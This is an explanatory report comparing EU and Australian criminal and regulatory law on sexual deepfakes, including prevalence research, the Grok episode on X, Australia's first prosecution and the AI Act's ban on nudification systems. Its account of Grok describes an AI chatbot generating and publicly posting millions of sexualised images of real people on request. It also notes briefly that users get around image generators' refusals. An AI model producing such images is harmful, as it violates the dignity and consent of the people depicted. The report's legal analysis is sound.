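# European Union and Australian Law on Sexual Deepfakes

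## What are sexual deepfakes, and who makes the law on them in the EU and Australia?

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered by technology, that depicts an identifiable person naked or in sexual activity without that person's consent. In both the European Union and Australia, criminal law covers people who make or share the material, while other rules cover the companies that build AI systems and the online platforms where the material spreads. Australia also has a dedicated regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), who can order a website to take an image down. Most of these laws date from 2024 or later, and the newest took effect around the start of December 2026.

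The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the AI technique behind the first examples, with "fake". According to Fedorczyk's *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, it comes from a Reddit user called "Deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted videos that put the faces of celebrities onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines the word much more broadly, as any AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This includes, for example, a fake speech by a politician.

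Sexual deepfakes are also part of a wider category, image-based sexual abuse, which *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law* (Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning, 2024) defines as creating, taking or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to distribute them, whether the images are genuine or manipulated. The category matters here because several of the laws and much of the survey research treat real and fake images together.

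Sexual deepfakes have become easier to make. Tech Times (2019) described a service that required 250 photos of a person to produce a video. A nudify service is an app or website designed or mainly used to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. The user uploads a single picture of a clothed person, perhaps copied from social media, and receives a picture in which the same person appears naked. General-purpose image generators can do much the same if their makers do not prevent it.

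### How common are they, and who appears in them?

Politicians, journalists and scholars often repeat that 96% or 98% of all deepfakes are pornographic. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, traced local politicians' use of the two numbers to different sources. Each is an old count by a company. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them non-consensual pornography. But Deeptrace, a firm that sold deepfake detection, drew only on English-language sources, and more than 13,000 of its videos came from nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography, according to Tech Times. Those sites supplied nearly nine tenths of the sample, so a figure like 96% was to be expected.

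The 98% figure is from 2023. Euronews (2023) reported that analysts for a website about identity fraud protection had studied 95,820 videos, and that 99% of the people targeted in the pornographic ones were women. Both companies counted videos, but nudify services mostly produce still images. Their percentages are a poor guide to the share of deepfakes that are sexual in 2026.

Counts of videos on particular websites are narrower but easier to interpret. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), by researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, examines what was then one of the largest sexual deepfake forums. In November 2023 the site hosted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. It closed in 2025.

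By then the means of making such images had spread well beyond specialist forums. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), researchers searched for downloadable versions of image generators that someone had adapted to reproduce the likeness of one real person. They found almost 35,000, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that they examined closely, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. (This 96% has nothing to do with Deeptrace's. It is the share of these tools that depict women, and not every one of them was meant for sexual images, though many were.)

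Surveys give a less lopsided picture. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), 2.2% of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries reported some form of victimisation through sexual deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents this figure as the share of people who had such images made of them. But the share for creation alone was 1.2%, and men reported it more often than women, according to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025).

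*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises a more recent online survey by Umbach and other researchers of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Overall, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, and in Australia the figure was 3.5%. Their targets were most often current or former sexual partners, and respondents reported sharing images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%). People may well under-report this conduct, so the true rates could be higher.

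The best evidence on teenagers is Australian. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, conducted in March and April 2026 with quotas and weights to match the national population. Before turning 18, 6.4% of them had sexual images of themselves shared without their consent. Of that group, 26% said AI was involved, or roughly 1.7% of everyone surveyed.

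Cubitt and colleagues conclude that abuse involving AI disproportionately targeted boys: 37.5% of the boys whose images someone had shared reported AI involvement, against 19.7% of the girls. But the margins of error are wide, because only about 120 respondents had experienced image sharing. Girls were also more likely to have experienced it, so about 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls reported image sharing that involved AI, a small gap for a sample of this size. The question covered "any AI", which could include a fake voice or a chatbot-written message as well as a fake nude. eSafety has described growing numbers of school incidents in which teenage boys make sexual deepfakes of girls, according to AAP's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

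Whether women are the main targets seems to depend on what researchers count. Women make up nearly all of the people depicted on the websites and in the tools that researchers have examined. Surveys also capture images shared among partners, friends and classmates, where men and boys appear much more often. However, surveys miss victims who never learn that an image exists.

In Umbach and colleagues' mid-2023 survey, men and women reported image-based sexual abuse of all kinds at the same rate, but women reported worse effects. One explanation, proposed in *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026), is that society judges women's sexuality more harshly, so a fabricated image damages a woman's reputation more than a man's.

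### Grok on X, January 2026

The largest known episode involved Grok, a chatbot, rather than a specialist forum or a nudify app. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users of X can ask Grok to do things by mentioning its public account in a post. In late December 2025, people began replying to other users' photographs with requests for Grok to alter them. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples. Grok then posted the altered pictures publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini.

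*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, gives one of two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made. A company that collects posts on X counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

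The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, is the source of the more widely quoted estimate of three million. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling that share up to all the images gave 3,002,712. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

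The two estimates are compatible, since CCDH's covers two more days and includes men and children. Neither is a count of sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. AFP noted that CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and underwear and did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown.

An earlier, smaller study for the research group AI Forensics, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), offers indirect evidence about consent. It covered 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. In a separate set of 20,000 Grok images from the same days, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted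 were probably ordinary users of X or minor influencers.

X first limited image creation to paying users on 8 January (9 January in some accounts). The following week, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

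Lawmakers had known about nudify services for years, but people had to seek those out. Grok made the same ability available to everyone on a major social network, free at first, and the resulting image often appeared directly beneath the victim's own photograph. Responsibility was also less clear, because a user typed each request but a company's system made the image and that company's account published it. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and some countries blocked Grok. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the decision to the outrage over Grok.

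The problem on X also extended beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh quotes an X post that invited readers to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes.

### Who makes the law

EU legislation comes in two main forms, regulations and directives. Once a regulation takes effect, it directly binds people, companies and authorities in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, as is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out what online platforms and search engines must do about illegal content. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national laws, and passing those laws is known as transposition.

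Under the EU's treaties, the Union can set minimum rules on what counts as a crime only through directives. Its criminal rules on sexual deepfakes are therefore in Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on combating violence against women and domestic violence (the Directive). Nobody can be charged under the Directive itself, so a prosecutor in Spain, for example, needs an offence in Spanish law. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to transpose the Directive into national law, and they may go further than it requires. Rigotti and colleagues expect the results to vary from country to country, whereas the same AI Act applies to AI companies throughout the Union.

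Australia's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal parliament can legislate. The list includes postal, telephone and similar services, which covers the internet, but not crime in general. Federal offences in this area therefore concern the use of a "carriage service", the legal term for a telecommunications service such as the internet or a phone network. The main one comes from the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), which deals with sending sexual material of adults without their consent.

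Prosecutors seldom have difficulty proving the link to telecommunications. If they can prove the conduct, the law presumes that the person used a carriage service (Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, 2024). The telecommunications power does not cover an image that someone makes offline and never sends. The states can legislate on crime without such a link, and they have their own offences, which differ from one another.

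These laws also differ in what happens to someone who breaks them. Suppose a man runs a colleague's holiday photo through a nudify service and posts the result on a social network. If this is a crime, police can investigate and prosecutors can charge him. Prosecutors must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and he can go to prison if convicted. In Australia, eSafety can also ask a court to order him to pay a civil penalty to the state. This requires a lower standard of proof and does not give him a criminal record, but his colleague does not receive the money.

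The social network and the nudify service may each have their own duties, even though neither posted the picture. These duties cover how a company runs its business, such as how it handles reports of illegal images or whether it may offer a particular tool. A regulator can enforce them without finding out who posted the picture. In the EU, regulators can often fine the company themselves, subject to appeal, while in Australia they generally have to go to court for a civil penalty.

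Sexual material that depicts anyone under 18 falls under separate and stricter law in both places, including when AI generated it.

The table gives the date on which each law was adopted, unless it says otherwise.

| Date | Law |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Online Safety Act 2021 (Australia) |
| 19 October 2022 | Digital Services Act (EU) |
| 14 May 2024 | Directive (EU) 2024/1385 |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act (EU) |
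| September 2024 | Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 (Australia), in force |
| July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, amending the AI Act (EU) |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act ban on nudification (EU), start of application |
| Around the start of December 2026 | New eSafety powers (Australia), in effect |

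## When is making or sharing a sexual deepfake a crime?

Under Australian federal law, it is a crime to send a sexual deepfake of an adult over the internet or a phone network without that adult's consent, even to one person. EU member states must punish people who make a sexual deepfake and then publish it, but the Directive does not require them to punish private sharing, and it may not cover images that show only nudity. Neither the Directive nor Australian federal law makes it a crime to make a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it, although some Australian states do.

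### What the Directive requires

The text adopted by the Council of the EU calls the offence "non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material". Article 5 defines it, and paragraph 1(b) deals with deepfakes. It applies when someone intentionally:

- produces, manipulates or alters images, videos or similar material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities;
- then makes the material accessible to the public through the internet or other communication technology;
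- does so without that person's consent; and
- is likely to cause that person serious harm by doing so.

National law must cover conduct that meets all four conditions, and the maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Courts can still impose a lighter sentence. A country can set a higher maximum or drop some of the conditions.

Paragraph 1(a) covers the publication of intimate images in general, and 1(c) covers threats to publish. A threat counts only if its purpose is to coerce someone to do, accept or refrain from an act. As Rigotti and colleagues explain, this includes blackmail for money and "sextortion", in which the offender demands more intimate images. It does not include an ex-partner's threat to publish a fake simply to frighten the victim.

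For nudify services, the most important limit is the phrase "engaged in sexually explicit activities" in paragraph 1(b). Paragraph 1(a) also mentions a person's "intimate parts", but 1(b) does not. Rigotti and colleagues conclude that 1(b) covers something like a conventional pornographic video but not a picture in which the victim is merely naked, which is what nudify apps typically produce. Critics pointed out this gap in the original draft, but the legislators did not close it. A prosecutor could try to use 1(a) instead, arguing that a fake nude shows a person's intimate parts. That argument is difficult because the body in the picture is not the victim's and the Directive has a separate paragraph for manipulated material.

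It is also unclear who counts as "the public". The first draft referred to "a multitude of end-users", which campaigners criticised as too narrow. The final wording is a little broader, but under a non-binding recital in the Directive's preamble, the material should potentially reach a significant number of people. The legislators' reason was that technology amplifies the harm. Rigotti and colleagues think that a victim's employer and coworkers might count as the public even if they are few, while the victim's family might not, even if the consequences are catastrophic. A closed chat group might or might not count.

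The Directive leaves out creation because the EU has limited powers over criminal law. The legislators relied on a treaty article that allows common rules on serious cross-border crime, including computer crime. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Estonia objected even to this, arguing that "computer crime" should mean only offences that people can commit exclusively through technology. Rigotti and colleagues accept that the legal basis explains the omission, but they urge member states to punish creation in their own laws because making the image already violates the victim's sexual autonomy. The legal basis does not explain why 1(b) omits nudity, since a fake nude on a public website crosses borders as easily as a fake sex video.

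The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the requirement of likely serious harm. The preamble says that courts can infer this from the objective circumstances. Rigotti and colleagues still worry that victims will have to give evidence about how the images affected them, and that police will be less willing to pursue some cases, such as those involving sex workers. They consider the conduct wrong regardless of its effects.

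Article 5 ends with a safeguard for freedom of expression, the arts and sciences, added after objections from many member states and some civil society groups. Rigotti and colleagues call it redundant because all EU law must already respect fundamental rights. It may still matter when a national court considers, for example, a satirical image of a politician.

Paragraph 1(b) treats making a deepfake and publishing it as a single offence. Someone who reposts a stranger's deepfake has not produced or altered anything, so a country that copied the paragraph word for word might be unable to convict them under it.

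### National laws in the EU

National laws differ widely, and the transposition deadline is still ahead. Fedorczyk writes that many national criminal codes in Europe do not yet criminalise sexual deepfakes. In a January note, the Portuguese women's organisation Plataforma Mulheres (2026) lists France, Germany and Spain among the countries with specific offences, while others still rely on general privacy or defamation law. The note covers intimate images generally, so it does not establish that all three have an offence designed for fakes.

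French law goes further than the Directive in several ways. Since May 2024, Article 226-8-1 of the French Penal Code has made it an offence to show the public "or a third party" a sexual montage of someone without that person's consent, including one generated by AI, so showing it to one person is enough. The image has to be sexual in character, a looser test than the Directive's requirement of sexually explicit activity, and prosecutors do not have to prove that serious harm was likely. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if the offender published the material online. A person who makes a fake but shows it to nobody does not commit this offence.

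Article 5 has no age limit, so it overlaps with the EU's older directive on child sexual abuse when the person depicted is a minor. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two sets of rules relate.

### Australia's federal offence

Australia already had a federal offence for sharing intimate images, but it was poorly suited to deepfakes. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* (2024), the opening of a Senate committee's report on the bill, the old offence required a person to use a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence, and to transmit "private sexual material". Material was private only if a reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances shown.

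The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, which covers the evidence to the same committee, includes an example from the federal prosecution service. If someone put a woman's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, the result would generally not be "private sexual material", because neither her face nor the video is private. If the offender had instead altered a sexual image that she had shared in confidence, the old offence would probably have applied. A victim's protection therefore depended on the source material, which made no difference to how the fake looked or how it affected her.

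Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced the privacy test with one based on consent. The new section 474.17A of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to use a carriage service to transmit material that shows, or appears to show, another person in a sexual pose or sexual activity. Nudity alone is enough if the material shows a sexual organ, the anal region or a woman's breasts. The person depicted must be, or appear to be, at least 18.

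"Transmit" includes publishing, advertising and making available. The offence does not require a minimum audience or serious harm. The sender must know that the other person does not consent to the transmission, or be reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes giving no thought to consent, so a man who forwards a fake nude cannot defend himself by saying that it never occurred to him to ask.

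The section applies whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered with technology. A note mentions deepfakes and includes audio, which the Directive's phrase "similar material" may not cover. The offence applies to anything transmitted after the Act came into force on 3 September 2024, even if the image is older.

There are four exceptions. Three cover law enforcement, court proceedings and genuine medical or scientific purposes. The fourth applies if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable, based on factors such as the nature of the material, its effect on privacy and the relationship between the people involved. The defendant must point to some evidence that an exception applies.

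The maximum sentence is six years in prison. Section 474.17AA raises it to seven if the offender also created or altered the material they transmitted, or if courts have already made at least three civil penalty orders against them for certain breaches of the Online Safety Act, such as posting intimate images without consent.

### Objections to the bill

The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, supported action on deepfakes but wanted a tighter offence. It stressed the need for clear and certain drafting in its 2024 account of its submission, *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*. It told a parliamentary committee that the new section could catch a wide range of innocuous conduct and leave police and prosecutors to decide which conduct to treat as criminal. It wanted prosecutors to have to prove that the conduct was unacceptable by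 community standards, instead of leaving defendants to raise its acceptability as an exception. A separate Senate committee, which checks bills for their effect on rights, asked whether the offence would catch images of non-sexual nudity and noted that the bill did not define "sexual pose".

The Attorney-General's Department replied that the reasonable person exception was meant to protect socially acceptable material. The objection mainly concerns real photographs, such as one taken at a nude beach. It is harder to think of an innocuous reason to send a realistic fake nude of someone without their consent, though satire might again be one.

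The Law Council also thought the penalties could be disproportionate, since comparable state offences carried maximums of around three years, and argued that recklessness should not be enough for an offence with a six-year maximum. The Senate committee considered the penalties proportionate. The old offence also carried a six-year maximum, but prosecutors had to prove that the material was private and that its use was menacing, harassing or offensive. The 2024 Act kept the maximum and removed both requirements.

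Several witnesses wanted the law to define consent. The department said the word had its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, and that it preferred not to define consent for one offence while the national law reform commission was studying the concept more broadly.

In *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*, the senator regretted that the committee had not had longer to consider the bill. He suggested keeping features of the older law and amending them to fix the problem prosecutors had identified. The government did not adopt this suggestion. In reply, the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry* said the bill should apply equally to real and fake material and to future technologies.

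The government agreed to review the threshold of three civil penalty orders after two years, which ended in September 2026. There was good reason to doubt that anyone would ever meet it. Julie Inman Grant, then eSafety Commissioner, told the committee that to her knowledge nobody had offended more than three times, and that informal action resolved over 80% of cases. Queensland's police added that civil orders do not appear in an interstate criminal history check, so officers might not know about them.

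### Why creation is a matter for the states

Many witnesses wanted a separate offence of creating a sexual deepfake. Clare McGlynn, who co-wrote the article on EU law, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak called creation the "new voyeurism". They argued that the law already punishes secret filming even if the victim never finds out and the offender never means to share the footage.

The Attorney-General's Department answered that federal powers over crime are limited and that the states usually deal with pure creation offences. Not every lawyer who gave evidence agreed that the constitution ruled one out. Two argued that generating an image with AI would itself involve a carriage service, which would be enough of a link for federal law. That may well be true of a website or an app, but it is doubtful for software that runs entirely on someone's own computer. The committee asked the government to keep working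 with the states on matching offences for creation, and for threats made without a carriage service. The government accepted this. (Threats made online or by phone can already fall under a more general federal offence of menacing or harassing someone.)

In August 2024, Victoria was the only Australian state that explicitly outlawed creating deepfakes, according to AAP's *Urgent call to pass deepfake sexual image sharing laws*. In New South Wales, parliamentary researcher Tom Gotsis found that state law did not prohibit creating sexual deepfakes of adults, and might not prohibit showing one to somebody or using one for blackmail in person. Federal law did not fill these gaps because it applied only to transmission, according to Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW*. New South Wales amended its Crimes Act in 2025. Creating, sharing or threatening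 to share sexually explicit deepfake images, videos or audio without consent is now an offence there, and courts can order offenders to delete the material, according to Digital Watch's *New South Wales criminalises AI sexual deepfakes*.

### The first prosecution under the 2024 Act

William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under the 2024 Act. He was 18 at the time of the offences, which began within weeks of the Act coming into force and ran from October 2024 to February 2025. Arise News' *First prosecution of its kind as teen faces charges* reported that he originally faced 20 federal charges and that prosecutors withdrew some after he pleaded guilty to others.

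Yeates took photographs from a teenager's social media account, including one of her school graduation, and turned them into pornographic images and videos. He posted them on X and another site with offensive captions. "These images of me were fake, but the impact they had is painfully real," she told the court, as quoted in Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026).

In October 2026 a judge sentenced Yeates to two years and three months in prison, but suspended the whole term on condition of a three-year good behaviour bond. According to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026), Yeates was convicted of two counts of the new aggravated offence, two of harassing or offensive use of a carriage service and one of making personal data available. The judge called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience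 and stay online indefinitely. Yeates's youth, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses, treatment and clean record counted in his favour. The judge also ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses.

This is a single case with an unusually young offender who pleaded guilty, so it is a poor guide to what other offenders can expect. But it shows that prosecutors can secure a conviction under the new offence, at least against someone who both made and posted the images.

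Prosecutors could also use older laws against deepfake creators. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that another man, Antonio Rotondo, received two years in prison in September 2026 after a jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including stalking, distributing intimate images and distributing child exploitation material. Police had arrested him in October 2023, almost a year before the 2024 Act existed, and he had already served the two years while awaiting trial. eSafety had brought a separate civil case against him.

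### One image, three steps

In the earlier example, a man runs a colleague's holiday photo through a nudify service without her knowledge. Both are adults, and the resulting image shows her naked but not in a sexual act.

**He keeps the image.** The Directive does not require any EU country to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without sharing it, and the French offence does not cover it. The AI Act's ban on nudification concerns AI systems and is not a criminal offence. In Australia, he has broken the law if he did this in Victoria or New South Wales. The federal offence almost certainly does not apply, even though he used the internet, because he sent the service an ordinary holiday photo and the service sent back the nude.

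**He sends it to one friend.** In Australia this is now a federal crime in every state, with a maximum sentence of seven years because he also made the image. If the friend forwards it, knowing that she does not consent or without considering whether she does, the friend faces up to six years. If he instead shows the friend the image on his phone, he has not transmitted it by carriage service, so only state law can apply. In the EU, one friend is probably not "the public", so the Directive still does not require member states to make this a crime. This is less certain if he sends the image to a group chat at work. Under French law, sending it to even one other person is a crime.

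**He posts it publicly.** The image is now accessible to the public, and a court could probably infer that serious harm is likely because her colleagues can see it. But the image shows only nudity, so if Rigotti and colleagues are right about the wording, a country could transpose Article 5 faithfully and still have no offence that covers it. Article 5 would plainly apply if he had instead made a fake video of her having sex. French law covers both the nude image and the video, with a maximum of three years in prison. In Australia, posting the image is the same federal offence as sending it to the friend, with the same seven-year maximum, though the larger audience will probably count against him at sentencing.

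## What does EU law require of AI companies and online platforms?

The AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' images, videos and audio as artificial. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned them from offering a system in the EU that is meant to make sexual deepfakes, or one that readily makes them because it lacks adequate safeguards. Under the DSA, online platforms must let people report illegal material and must deal with the reports, but they do not have to check everything that users post. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their own services create.

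### Labels on AI-generated material

Article 50 of the AI Act divides labelling duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them for anything other than personal non-professional activity. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that providers must add machine-readable marks so that software can detect AI-generated or altered material, while deployers must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake. The provider's mark can be invisible to a viewer, such as a pattern hidden in the pixels or information attached to the file.

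Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the exceptions for providers, which cover tools that only assist with standard editing, tools that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, and uses authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime. A tool that undresses the person in a photograph plainly alters the photograph substantially, so the second exception would not cover it. Deployers have a similar exception for detecting or prosecuting crime, and a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

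Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but deployers had no such grace period. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has issued guidelines on these duties, and there is also a voluntary code of practice. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, such codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not automatically count as compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can set binding rules instead.

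Labels work well against deception, such as a fake speech by a politician, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The woman William Yeates targeted in Australia made this point in court. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, similarly said in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that being transparent about such material, or removing it after the harm is done, "is not nearly enough".

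The deployer's duty also does not cover many people who make sexual deepfakes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement is not a deployer, because he is acting in a personal capacity. Someone who sells fakes to order is probably a deployer.

Marks are more useful for detection. A platform can scan uploads for them, and a victim or prosecutor can use one as evidence that an image is fake. But a missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is real. Taking a screenshot can remove information attached to the file, people who run open-source software on their own computers may be able to switch marking off, and operators of illegal nudify services have little reason to add marks.

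### What the ban covers

Before the ban, EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews that people saw a gap in the law and treated the Omnibus as a chance to fill it.

The new point (ba) in Article 5(1) of the AI Act bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, with narrow exceptions, mainly for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

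Point (ba) covers mere nudity, which the Directive's offence on manipulated material may not cover. The preamble lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partially nude images that reveal none of these. Grok helped to bring about the ban, but many of the images that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis. A system that produced only such images would generally fall outside the ban.

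An image is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even if the setting is absurd or the body does not match the person's real one. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not count as realistic.

The amendment does not define "identifiable". EU data protection law uses the same word for anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, and a court could well adopt that meaning. A distinctive tattoo or a username could then make the person in a fake identifiable, even if the face is hidden.

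Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must relate to the particular generation or manipulation. Posting a holiday photo or sharing a real nude with a partner does not count as consent to a fake nude. A company could still lawfully offer a tool for making sexual images of consenting adults, but according to the preamble, it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

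An exclusion in paragraph 1b could create doubt about face-swapping tools. A system does not "manipulate" material under this paragraph if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. The legislators' examples are harmless, such as changing an image's background or brightness. But a tool that puts a woman's face onto an existing pornographic video also leaves the nudity and sexual activity unchanged. The better reading is probably that such a tool generates new material, since the result shows her in a sexual act for the first time. The wording could have been clearer about face-swapping, which was the original form of sexual deepfake.

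### Purpose-built and general systems

A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, as with a typical nudify service. The other concerns general systems, such as chatbots and image generators. It arises when:

- the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works;
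- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification; and
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The preamble's examples of safeguards include removing certain images from training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Providers must also consider foreseeable attempts to get around these measures, so a company could not excuse itself by saying that users had to reword their requests.

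Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertisements does not break it, even if the system once produces a nude by accident. A man who nudifies his colleague in private is probably not a deployer and so falls outside the ban, but the ban still covers the service he uses.

The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets an acceptable failure rate. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of people, but that users can get around the blocks. If even leading companies' safeguards can be bypassed, a standard based on the state of the art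 may allow some failures.

The legislators argue that they ask only for reasonable and adequate measures, and that this keeps the burden on companies proportionate. A fixed technical list would also date quickly. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, so companies must already comply without final guidance. Even the final version is unlikely to settle disputes. The Commission acknowledges that its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

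Open-source models raise a harder problem, because a developer cannot withdraw or correct a model once other people have copied it. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch warned that holding developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text partly addresses this objection by excluding results that require significant technical modification and by making the corrective measures expected of a developer depend partly on how the system was released. Koever adds that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system.

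This puts responsibility on the person who made the dangerous change, which seems fair, but that person may be anonymous and hard to find. It is also unclear how much modification counts as "significant". Small add-ons that let an image generator depict a particular woman are easy to download and use.

### Who enforces the ban, and against whom?

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower, as Jarovsky points out. The maximum for a small nudify operator with a turnover of €2 million is therefore €140,000.

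National authorities enforce the ban in most cases. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces it for AI systems built into very large platforms, and for most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This includes Grok on X, but generally not a small website that uses another company's model. Individuals can complain to the relevant authority or go directly to court.

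Some national authorities are very new. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority, according to the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026). Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which Koever says received more than 40 additional posts for its AI work.

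On the morning of 2 December, journalists found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the sites attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU reported that the only site that seemed to be down was governed by Estonian law, and that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research.

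The reporters also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began generating a nude without payment, and six displayed the result for free. Using a picture of nobody real made the test ethical, but it also meant that the resulting nudes were not themselves prohibited material. The test is still good evidence that the sites do little to check uploads. Their main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. This records only the user's statement, but the law requires the consent of the person in the picture.

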